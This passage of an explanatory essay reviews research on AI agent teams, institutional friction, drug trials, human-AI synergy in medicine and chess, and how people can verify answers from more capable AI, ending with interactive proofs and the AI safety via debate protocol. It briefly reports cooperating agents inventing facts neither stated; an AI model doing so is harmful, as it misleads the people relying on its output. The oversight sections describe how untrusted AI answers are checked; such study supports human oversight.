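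On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while no type of team exceeded 35% and independent agents reached only 17%. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Because the steps had to be done in order, dividing them added communication without letting the agents work in parallel.

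Coordination added turns in every arrangement. Independent agents took 58% more turns than a single agent, debating agents 263% more, agents under an orchestrator 285% more, and the combined arrangement 515% more. From this trend, Kim and colleagues project that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent seven.

They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused and do not count wrong answers, so they are weak evidence that central control prevents wrong answers. Independent agents failed at 63% of tasks, teams with an orchestrator at 54%, single agents at 53% and debating agents at 52%. So central control largely offset the extra failures that came from splitting up the work, and debate among equals offset them about as well.

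The study's most robust finding is more encouraging for critics of hierarchy. The better a single agent did on a task, the less a team helped, and when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make the results worse. Giving the whole job to one worker is the surest way to avoid coordination, and better models can do bigger jobs alone. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and their successors presumably need teams for fewer tasks. A company in a hurry might still pay for a team, since the study kept the computing budget fixed and did not test the effect of spending more.

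*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated the effect of a manager's authority to send work back. Five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote a business report on each of 43 laptops, once with a manager that could send work back up to twice and once with a manager that could only comment. The reports made without this authority scored slightly higher for usefulness, 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62, and the team with it used 51.5% more tokens. The writers' first drafts were equally good in both teams. After the manager had sent work back, the final reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The agents seem to have followed the manager's feedback by writing more vaguely.

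The gap is small, and the judges were the same five language models that had written the reports. The flat team also had fixed roles, a fixed order of work and a critic, so the result counts only against giving a manager the power to reject work that it can't properly check. Agachan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI manager improved a team of human workers through communication alone. An AI may turn out to be a good manager, in which case the hierarchy would remain, with an AI in charge.

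Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they call the efficient size. But total token use kept rising as they added agents, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. This part of the study did not measure whether the applications improved, so eight agents may not have been worth the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues then put specialised agents under a coordinator, following a plan from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Quality and cost were comparable with those of other systems, but the work took longer.

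Agents also lose a good deal of performance when they have to share information, and this can happen without tiredness or wounded pride. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents each see part of a problem that one agent could solve alone. The pairs do worse than a single agent, partly because they invent facts that neither of them has stated or fail to combine what they know. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues, who tried seven systems of cooperating agents on more than 200 tasks and often found hardly any gain over a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles, and about 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or not passing on what they knew.

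Better training may fix some of these coordination problems. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests pairs of coding agents on overlapping features of one program, argues that fixed protocols mask the coordination problem without solving it. That may be true of what the agents can do by themselves. But people also rely on protocols, and a company that coordinates well with them has solved its problem for practical purposes.

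### What friction is for

Suppose a form waits three weeks in someone's inbox for a ten-minute review. The review may protect many people, but the wait protects no one. One can test whether a step is waste by asking what would go wrong if it took no time and what would go wrong if it were skipped. If nothing would go wrong either way, the step is waste. If only skipping it would cause trouble, the step is useful but the delay is not, and AI may help a lot.

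Much of the useful friction in institutions comes from checks that catch errors. A pharmacist who checks a prescription may notice that two drugs interact, and an AI could make the same check in seconds. Checks work best when the checkers make different mistakes. If a doctor and a pharmacist each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If an AI writes the prescription and a copy of that AI checks it, the pair may still miss one in ten, because both overlook the same errors.

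Other steps assign responsibility. An engineer who signs off on a bridge can lose her licence if it falls down, which gives her a reason to refuse an unsafe design. An AI that does her calculations has no licence at stake. She will also want time to check the calculations, however quickly the AI produces them.

Some decisions also require consent from the people they affect. A town may hold a hearing before it builds a road, and patients agree to an operation before a surgeon begins. A model might predict with near certainty what the residents or the patient would say. That would be useful for planning, but no prediction, however fast or accurate, gives anybody permission to proceed.

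In their draft article *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey make functions like these central to their case. They argue that institutions such as courts and universities work because they have assigned roles, a hierarchy that makes someone accountable, and experts whose judgement people accept as legitimate. AI, they argue, erodes expertise, removes the points at which people would stop to reflect or disagree, and isolates people from one another. They think this follows from the way current AI systems work, even if nobody intends it. They admit that slow and expensive institutions also lose public trust. They discuss a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson to allow AI in bureaucracies only where humans remain clearly accountable and staff can verify its work, but they doubt that such safeguards will hold, because people under pressure take shortcuts.

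Some evidence supports the worry about shortcuts. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a smaller share of code changes got human review as AI use grew, though there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that human teammates object to bad ideas, while an AI tends to agree. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better on average, because all their ideas were better.

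So disagreement has some of the benefits that Hartzog and Silbey attribute to it, but in this experiment AI more than made up for its loss. Their conclusion that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions goes much further than this evidence. A court loses none of its accountability when it uses AI to find a misfiled document, though it loses most of it if an AI writes its judgments and the judge signs them without reading them.

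### A drug from candidate to approval

Drug development involves every kind of friction described above. In the United States, a company tests a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. It runs trials in three phases, usually with more people in each, and submits the results to the FDA to get the drug approved.

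| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Choosing compounds and predicting harm | Growing cells, dosing animals and waiting |
| Permission to start | Writing the application | Ethics review, and up to 30 days for the FDA to object |
| Three phases of trials | Finding patients and analysing data | Each patient's consent, and time for the drug to help or harm |
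| FDA review | Assembling the evidence and checking it | Officials who answer for the decision |

As a rough illustration, suppose AI cuts the laboratory and animal tests from 18 months to 12, getting permission for the trials from three to one, the trials themselves from 72 to 60 by finding patients sooner, writing the final application from six to nothing, and the FDA's review from 12 to six. The total falls from 111 months to 79, which makes the process 1.4 times as fast. A company would gladly pay for this, but the trials now take up three quarters of the total, and most of that trial time is spent treating and observing patients.

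AI could help more by picking better drugs to test. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, a third of those pass the second and 25–30% of those pass the third, so about 6% pass all three. If AI doubled that share, the same number of first-phase trials would yield twice as many successful drugs, though each drug would take as long as before.

Better drugs can also need smaller trials. To compare two treatments with the usual statistical standards, a trial needs roughly

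*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

patients in each group, where *d* is the size of the drug's effect in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients, and with an effect of 0.8 it needs only 25. But a drug may also do harm, and a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 is as hard to find in an excellent drug as in a mediocre one. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, a trial needs about 3,000 patients. An AI that predicted side effects reliably could reduce this number, though regulators would first want to see how its predictions had turned out in real patients.

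Some of the friction in trials is waste. When a study involved twenty hospitals, each hospital's ethics board might review the same plan. Since 2020, US rules have required a single review for most federally funded studies of this kind. Officials removed the duplication by changing a rule, without needing AI.

### How fast can AI get around the obstacles?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the most optimistic writers on this question, but even he doesn't expect friction to vanish. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. For example, cells grow at their own pace however clever the scientist is. He thinks these factors will hold AI back a great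 deal at first.

Over time, though, he expects AI to find ways around most of them, apart from the laws of physics. Researchers might learn to do in a dish what now requires live animals. AI might help improve the trial system or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to measure, and points out that regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

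By Amdahl's law, making each drug arrive ten times sooner would mean removing at least 90% of the time, and the schedule above removed 29%. Amodei can reply that he is counting discoveries, which can multiply if many projects run at once, and that better science would replace whole steps that the schedule only shortened. His vaccine example is good evidence that institutions can hurry when everyone wants them to, but weaker evidence that more intelligence would make them hurry. Governments paid in advance, companies overlapped their trial phases, and the virus spread so fast that enough trial participants soon fell ill to show whether the vaccines worked.

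In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slow. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products and reorganising work around them. They expect the last stage to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution is justified. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

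Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a tool from reorganising work around it. This is their answer to the objection that chatbots need no new buildings and that people took them up very quickly. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but used it for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, so the figures are dated, but the distinction is still useful.

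Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The software company that He and colleagues studied raised its output quickly, partly by letting more code skip human review, which is the kind of workaround Amodei has in mind. But Demirer and colleagues found that releases of finished software grew much less than the amount of code, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Software is also an easy case, since a software company can drop its own review rules whenever it likes, while a drug company has to follow the FDA's. The harder test of Amodei's forecast is whether drugs that enter trials now reach patients much sooner than earlier ones did. If their trials and review take as long as in the unassisted schedule above, we will know in about 2034.

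## Do people working with AI beat the better of the two alone?

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people with AI proposed better ideas than people without it. But none of the four groups was an AI working alone, and the AI might have scored just as well by itself. The experiment could therefore show augmentation (people do better with AI than without it) but not synergy (people with AI do better than either alone).

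### The average over 420 papers

Hundreds of other experiments have compared people with and without AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of 420 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In this meta-analysis, they converted each comparison to an *effect size*, which is measured on a common scale, and then averaged the effect sizes.

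| Combined system compared with | Effect sizes | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 1,955 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the person and the AI | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The scale is Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points and a *g* of −0.35 is a loss of 3.5 points. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the gain puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. On average, then, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

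The figure for synergy rests on much less evidence than the one for augmentation, because only 54 experiments measured how the AI did alone, while 451 compared the pair with the person. The synergy results also varied a great deal. An estimated 93.8% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance (the *I*² statistic), so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Without eight outliers, the average loss shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically distinguishable from zero.

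The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. When a person and an AI are about equally good, which of them scores higher in a given experiment depends on luck, and the pair has to beat the score of whichever was luckier. The bias is small when one is clearly better than the other.

This result repeats that of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than the person alone (+0.64) but worse than the better of the two (−0.23). Margondai and colleagues object that most of those experiments predate the current language models and used simple systems that sort cases into categories. The objection was fair in 2024, but much of it doesn't apply to the new review, which covers only generative AI and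 has almost no experiments in common with the old one.

The 2024 study also found that the outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. On average, pairs did better than either member alone when the person was better (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

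| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding who is right when the AI disagrees with her. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

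Two findings offer some hope for synergy. In the 2024 study, pairs averaged +0.19 against the better of the two when they created something, such as a text or an image, and −0.27 when they chose between fixed options. The average for creative tasks came from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero. In the 2026 review, synergy was greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (*p* = 0.031), which makes sense because each part can then go to whichever does it better. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and about one in twenty tests should fall below 0.05 by chance. They call these findings exploratory.

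Both averages leave out the cases that proponents may care about most, which are tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone. The 2024 study excluded such tasks because it required each experiment to measure the person, the AI and the pair on the same task. For example, a reporter and an AI might uncover a fraud that neither could uncover alone, because the AI can read a million pages overnight and the reporter can visit a witness at home. Synergy is easy to achieve on such tasks, since either one alone would score nothing.

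### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents did most of the work of the 2026 review. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records, picked 2,403 for a full reading, and extracted the numbers from the 420 papers that met the criteria. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, recheck 30 random papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the originals at screening and 83% at the full reading, where they differed only because it couldn't access some papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose extracted numbers it checked.

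Finding no errors in 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in the rest. If one paper in twenty contained a wrong number, a random sample of 30 would include none of those papers about a fifth of the time. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, in which case one won't catch the other's.

Even so, the agents' mistakes are unlikely to have changed the sign of the average. Random errors would make the average less precise without pushing it in one direction, and the earlier study found the same pattern in different experiments. The estimated gain over the person alone is more likely to be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review is slow, so most of the experiments probably used weaker models than the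 ones that read the papers.

### Experiments that teach people nothing

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments didn't give people a fair chance. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study. In a typical experiment, participants came for a single session, had no practice, answered about 30 questions and never learned which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition that gave people this kind of feedback.

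Without feedback, a participant can't learn, for example, that the AI is good with photographs taken in daylight and poor with those taken at night. She can only trust or distrust it on all photographs alike. Berger and colleagues therefore compared the synergy figures from conditions with and without feedback.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
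| Those where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

The gap is widest where the AI gave explanations. One possible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and people can learn which explanations to believe only if they see the results.

These numbers are suggestive at best. Only one of the four, the −0.31, is clearly different from zero, and the +0.30 comes from just 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

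In three studies with data on each question, participants who had useful signals gradually learned to side with an AI that was better than they were. This raises the pair's score towards the AI's, but the pair can't beat the AI if the person always sides with it. To do that, the person has to learn to recognise the AI's mistakes, and in much real work the feedback comes late or never. A doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may not hear whether the diagnosis was right.

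### Eight ways to be right or wrong

Explaining why a pair falls short requires looking at individual decisions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies each decision by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible patterns. It counts these patterns in seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then decided. In one study, radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans, and in another, orthopaedic surgeons looked for fractures in X-rays of the spine.

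| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 161 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 38 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **1,548** | **288** |

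On the knee scans, the radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time and the AI's were right 80% of the time. The radiologists' final decisions were right 77% of the time. So the AI helped them slightly, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied its answer.

The person or the AI was right in all but 83 of the 1,548 cases, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 94.6%. Working together could therefore have improved accuracy a lot, but the pair lost nearly all of that potential gain in choosing between their two answers.

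The reason is in the disagreements. Suppose that when the person and the AI give the same answer, the pair keeps it. The pair can then differ from the AI only where the person overrules it, and so

pair's correct answers − AI's correct answers = times rightly overruled − times wrongly overruled.

The radiologists rightly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. In another 12 cases, they abandoned an answer that they and the AI had both given. Eleven of those changes were for the worse, a net loss of 10 more. Together, these losses account for the whole difference between the AI's 1,242 correct answers and the pair's 1,196.

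Campagner and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which assumes that the pair keeps the answers they agree on. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair achieves synergy exactly when the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the person overrules it. If the person is more accurate, the pair achieves synergy exactly when the person is wrong more often than right in the cases where the pair adopts the AI's answer instead. The theorem follows almost directly from the arithmetic above, but it is useful for identifying which cases to count. A hospital that knows only how accurate its doctors and software are can't tell whether they will do better together.

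The surgeons who read the spinal X-rays met the condition easily. Alone, they were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, but together they were right 88% of the time. The surgeons were right to overrule the AI in 45 of 54 cases and right to give way to it in 38 of 43. They could have done slightly better, because they also changed 26 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, and 16 of those changes were mistakes.

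The totals should be treated with some caution because they don't match the paper's description, which must leave something out. It describes 12 radiologists and 120 knee injuries, which would make 1,440 decisions, and seven surgeons and 12 X-rays, which would make 84. Twelve X-rays is also a very small sample for drawing conclusions about X-rays in general.

### Seven clinical cases

The same table gives the accuracy of the person, the AI and the pair in all seven studies.

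| Task | Person | AI | Together | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | Simulated |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | Simulated |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | Simulated |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | Simulated |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | Real |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Simulated |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | Real |

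Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, the three in which people were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the pair's accuracy fell between the person's and the AI's. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis well. But in five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the AI, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. Both studies with a real AI found synergy, but people were also more accurate than the AI in both, so the table can't show whether the synergy came from using a real AI or from people being more accurate.

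Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it, but their own counts suggest nearly the opposite. In those four studies, people kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and in at least 84% of those where they were right and the AI was wrong. They fell short mostly because they also kept their answer when it was wrong.

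The paper recommends, among other remedies, having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they keep thinking for themselves. People already did this in all seven studies, and it may even have made them more reluctant to change their answers. A better remedy for stubbornness would be to let people see how often they were wrong to overrule the AI, as Berger and colleagues propose.

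### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

As the AI gets better, the condition for synergy gets harder to meet. Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 questions, only the AI will be right on about 24 and only she will be right on about 14. She doesn't know which are which. To gain more than she loses, when they disagree she must be more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times as likely to overrule the AI if it is wrong as if it is right.

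| AI's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the person is right | How many times likelier she must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one | Score with perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37% | 1.7 | 94% |
| 90% | 21% | 3.9 | 97% |
| 95% | 11% | 8.1 | 98.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 42 | 99.7% |

With an AI that is right 99% of the time, she is still right in one of every 43 disagreements. The pair could in principle do better than the AI alone, but she has to find that one case while rarely overruling the AI in the other 42.

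The same comparison applies to the clinicians' results. For synergy, the radiologists needed to be about 1.3 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. They were only 1.1 times as likely, because they overruled 91% of its wrong answers but also 84% of its right ones. The surgeons were 4.7 times as likely, because they overruled 90% of their AI's wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones. That would have been enough for synergy even with a considerably better AI.

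The table assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. If both find the same cases hard, as people and AI often do, she will be right in even fewer disagreements. If they find different cases hard, or she knows something the AI doesn't, such as what the patient told her, the task gets easier. Defenders of combined systems would say that this is the point of having a person there, and they may well be right where she has such information.

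### Chess with a computer partner

Chess has the longest record of an AI partner getting better. Vinge suggested tournaments for teams of people and computers in 1993. In May 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later, he played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a chess program during the games. It ended 3–3. Kasparov called this format "advanced chess", and people later called the teams *centaurs*.

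Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments let people enter with any mixture of players and programs. Grandmasters took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first one using ordinary chess software. Their win became a popular example of human-AI teamwork because their skill seems to have been in working with the programs.

Shoresh and Loewenstein write in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) that a centaur consistently took first place in these tournaments, although the programs were already better than any human player. The second tournament is a less clear case, because the winning entry was built around Hydra, a chess supercomputer from the United Arab Emirates, and it is hard to say how much its human operators contributed. In 2017, however, a program won a large freestyle event, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov still maintained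 that year that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the strongest program.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs to study how the advantage fades. Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, stood in for the human. Its partner was Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

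When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 0.40 points a game alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored up to 0.50. With a manager that had learned from experience which partner to trust in which positions, but had never been taught to play, the team scored 0.54. An "oracle" that could look ahead to see how each choice would turn out scored 0.80. A manager's skill at chess turned out to matter less than knowing its partners, which is encouraging for amateurs like Cramton and Zackery. (The strong engine would have scored 0.94 had it simply played the games itself.)

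Then Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela stronger in three steps, while Maia stayed the same. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points. After the first step the managers could still build a team that beat Leela alone, but after the second and third they couldn't. The oracle still could, by calling on Maia sparingly. So even a much weaker player sometimes had the better move, but no manager without foresight could tell when, which is the same problem as with the one disagreement in 43. The programs played without searching ahead, which keeps them well below the best engines, and no people took part. But the result fits the history of freestyle chess, in which centaurs lost ground as the programs improved.

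### Does a person still add anything to the best engines?

Correspondence chess is the best place to look, as players have days for each move and may use any engine they like. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a question on the forum LessWrong, takes the game's survival as a sign that people still add something. It suggests, with low confidence, that players prepare openings that look harmless in a quick engine search but turn out well in a deep one. The game's survival is weak evidence, though, because people also still run marathons even though cars are faster.

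Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Championship, provides better evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes games he won before the current engines existed by finding moves that earlier engines had misjudged. In 2017, for example, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new move that seemed at first to lose a piece. He thought of the idea himself and used a computer to confirm it. This is a good example of synergy, since neither he nor the engines of the time would likely have played the move with confidence alone.

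Edwards thinks engines based on neural networks, which became widely available shortly before he wrote, have changed this. Strong tournaments now regularly end without anyone winning a game. Decades earlier, Hans Berliner had won the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more, and one of his wins was due to an opponent's clerical error. He thinks the main hope left for people is to manoeuvre slowly towards a distant goal. He tried this in the final, and spent 37 moves luring a single pawn one step forward. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the next step would have taken longer than that, so he tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

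A person now probably adds very little to the results of the best engines, but the evidence doesn't quite prove it. Every entrant in a correspondence tournament is a person with an engine, so the results compare centaurs with each other and not with an engine alone. Some centaurs may also do better because they have faster computers or spend more hours on analysis. And if two excellent engines nearly always draw, a person who finds slightly better moves will nearly always draw too, so her contribution wouldn't show in the score. Measuring it would require matches between centaurs and the same engine playing alone on the same hardware, preferably from starting positions that are hard to draw.

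*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes this history as a moving boundary between the decisions on which a person still improves the result and those on which the stronger partner does at least as well alone. It warns against treating the history as simply a success or a failure for human-AI collaboration. In chess the boundary moved a long way in about twenty years. It may not move as far in medicine or law, where people often have information that the AI lacks and there is no equivalent of playing on to checkmate to settle who was right.

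### When the credit belongs to the AI

People working with an AI can outperform people alone simply because the AI is better at the task. The pairs that looked for fake hotel reviews were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Comparing the pairs only with people would miss that the AI did four percentage points better without human help.

Many reports of superhuman pairs don't measure how well the AI does alone. More than nine in ten of the effect sizes in the 2026 review lack this measurement, so nobody can tell whether those pairs did better than the AI, equally well or worse. Where the AI is much stronger than the person, the safest guess is that the pair did worse. The measurement is usually easy to make, since it only requires giving the AI the same questions without human help.

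The AI may still have removed the limit on people by itself, as the clerk's pocket calculator did, but proponents credit the pair. In the hotel-review case, the AI had escaped the limit and the people brought part of it back.

There may still be good reasons to keep a person in the pair. Someone has to be responsible for a diagnosis, and a patient may want to discuss it with a doctor who understands it. A person may also notice that the AI is answering the wrong question, an ability that a test with fixed questions can't measure. A hospital that keeps its radiologists for these reasons could still have them accept the AI's reading of a knee scan unless they can point to something the AI didn't take into account, such as an old operation. Following the AI on every scan in the study would have given 46 more correct answers.

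## Can people rely on results they could not have found or checked alone?

The researchers could count those 46 answers because they already knew what was wrong with each knee. When a question has never been answered before, there is no known answer to compare against, so people need some other way to tell whether an AI's answer is right. According to premise 5 (reliability), people can trust the AI's answer even where they cannot check it.

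### Checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to split 8,633 into two smaller factors. If she tries the prime numbers in order, she succeeds on the 24th, which is 89. If an AI tells her that the answer is 89 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. For a well-chosen number of 600 digits, no published method would find the factors in a lifetime on today's computers, yet a laptop can check proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. She can therefore rely on the answer without knowing how the AI found it or whether the AI is usually right.

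Computer scientists make this precise with *polynomial time*. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

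The charity that had to choose among 100 projects gets only part of this benefit. If an AI proposes a combination, the charity can assess how much good it would do, but can't confirm that it is the best one without considering the others. Many practical claims have the same form, such as the claim that a program has no security holes or that a summary leaves out nothing important.

Other answers are hard to check because the check takes years or depends on human judgement throughout. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of economic policy, where several years of growth figures might show whether the advice was good. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of legal contracts, in which misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions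 of dollars.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

A checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

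*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an *interactive proof* as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The verifier should accept a true statement and, with high probability, reject a false one. In 1992, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One example is determining whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

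So a weak checker can in principle verify far more than it could compute, which supports premise 5. But Shamir's theorem requires an exact mathematical description of the problem, and nobody has one for whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem no longer holds in general once the computation can consult a "black box", such as a person whose judgements follow no known formula.

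Chen and colleagues explain why. If a conclusion depends on every one of 10,000 human judgements being right, the verifier has to check all 10,000. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stand even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. Suppose it would take errors in more than 5% of the judgements to overturn the conclusion. If that many were wrong, 60 random checks would find at least one error with a probability of

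1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95,

whether there were 10,000 judgements or 10 million. (The actual protocols are more complicated, because the prover might also lie about which judgements the computation called for.) An estimate of public opinion is robust in this sense. A contract that one comma can ruin isn't.

### A debate about prime numbers

Another approach is to have a second AI look for mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to be the one the judge picks.

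One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her claim between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge confirms that 4 + 3 = 7. The other debater, Bob, knows there are only two primes from 9 to 16, so he challenges that half.

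Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges 13 to 16. She claims that one of 13 and 14 is prime and one of 15 and 16 is prime, and he challenges the second claim. She now has to say whether 15 or 16 is the prime, and chooses 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

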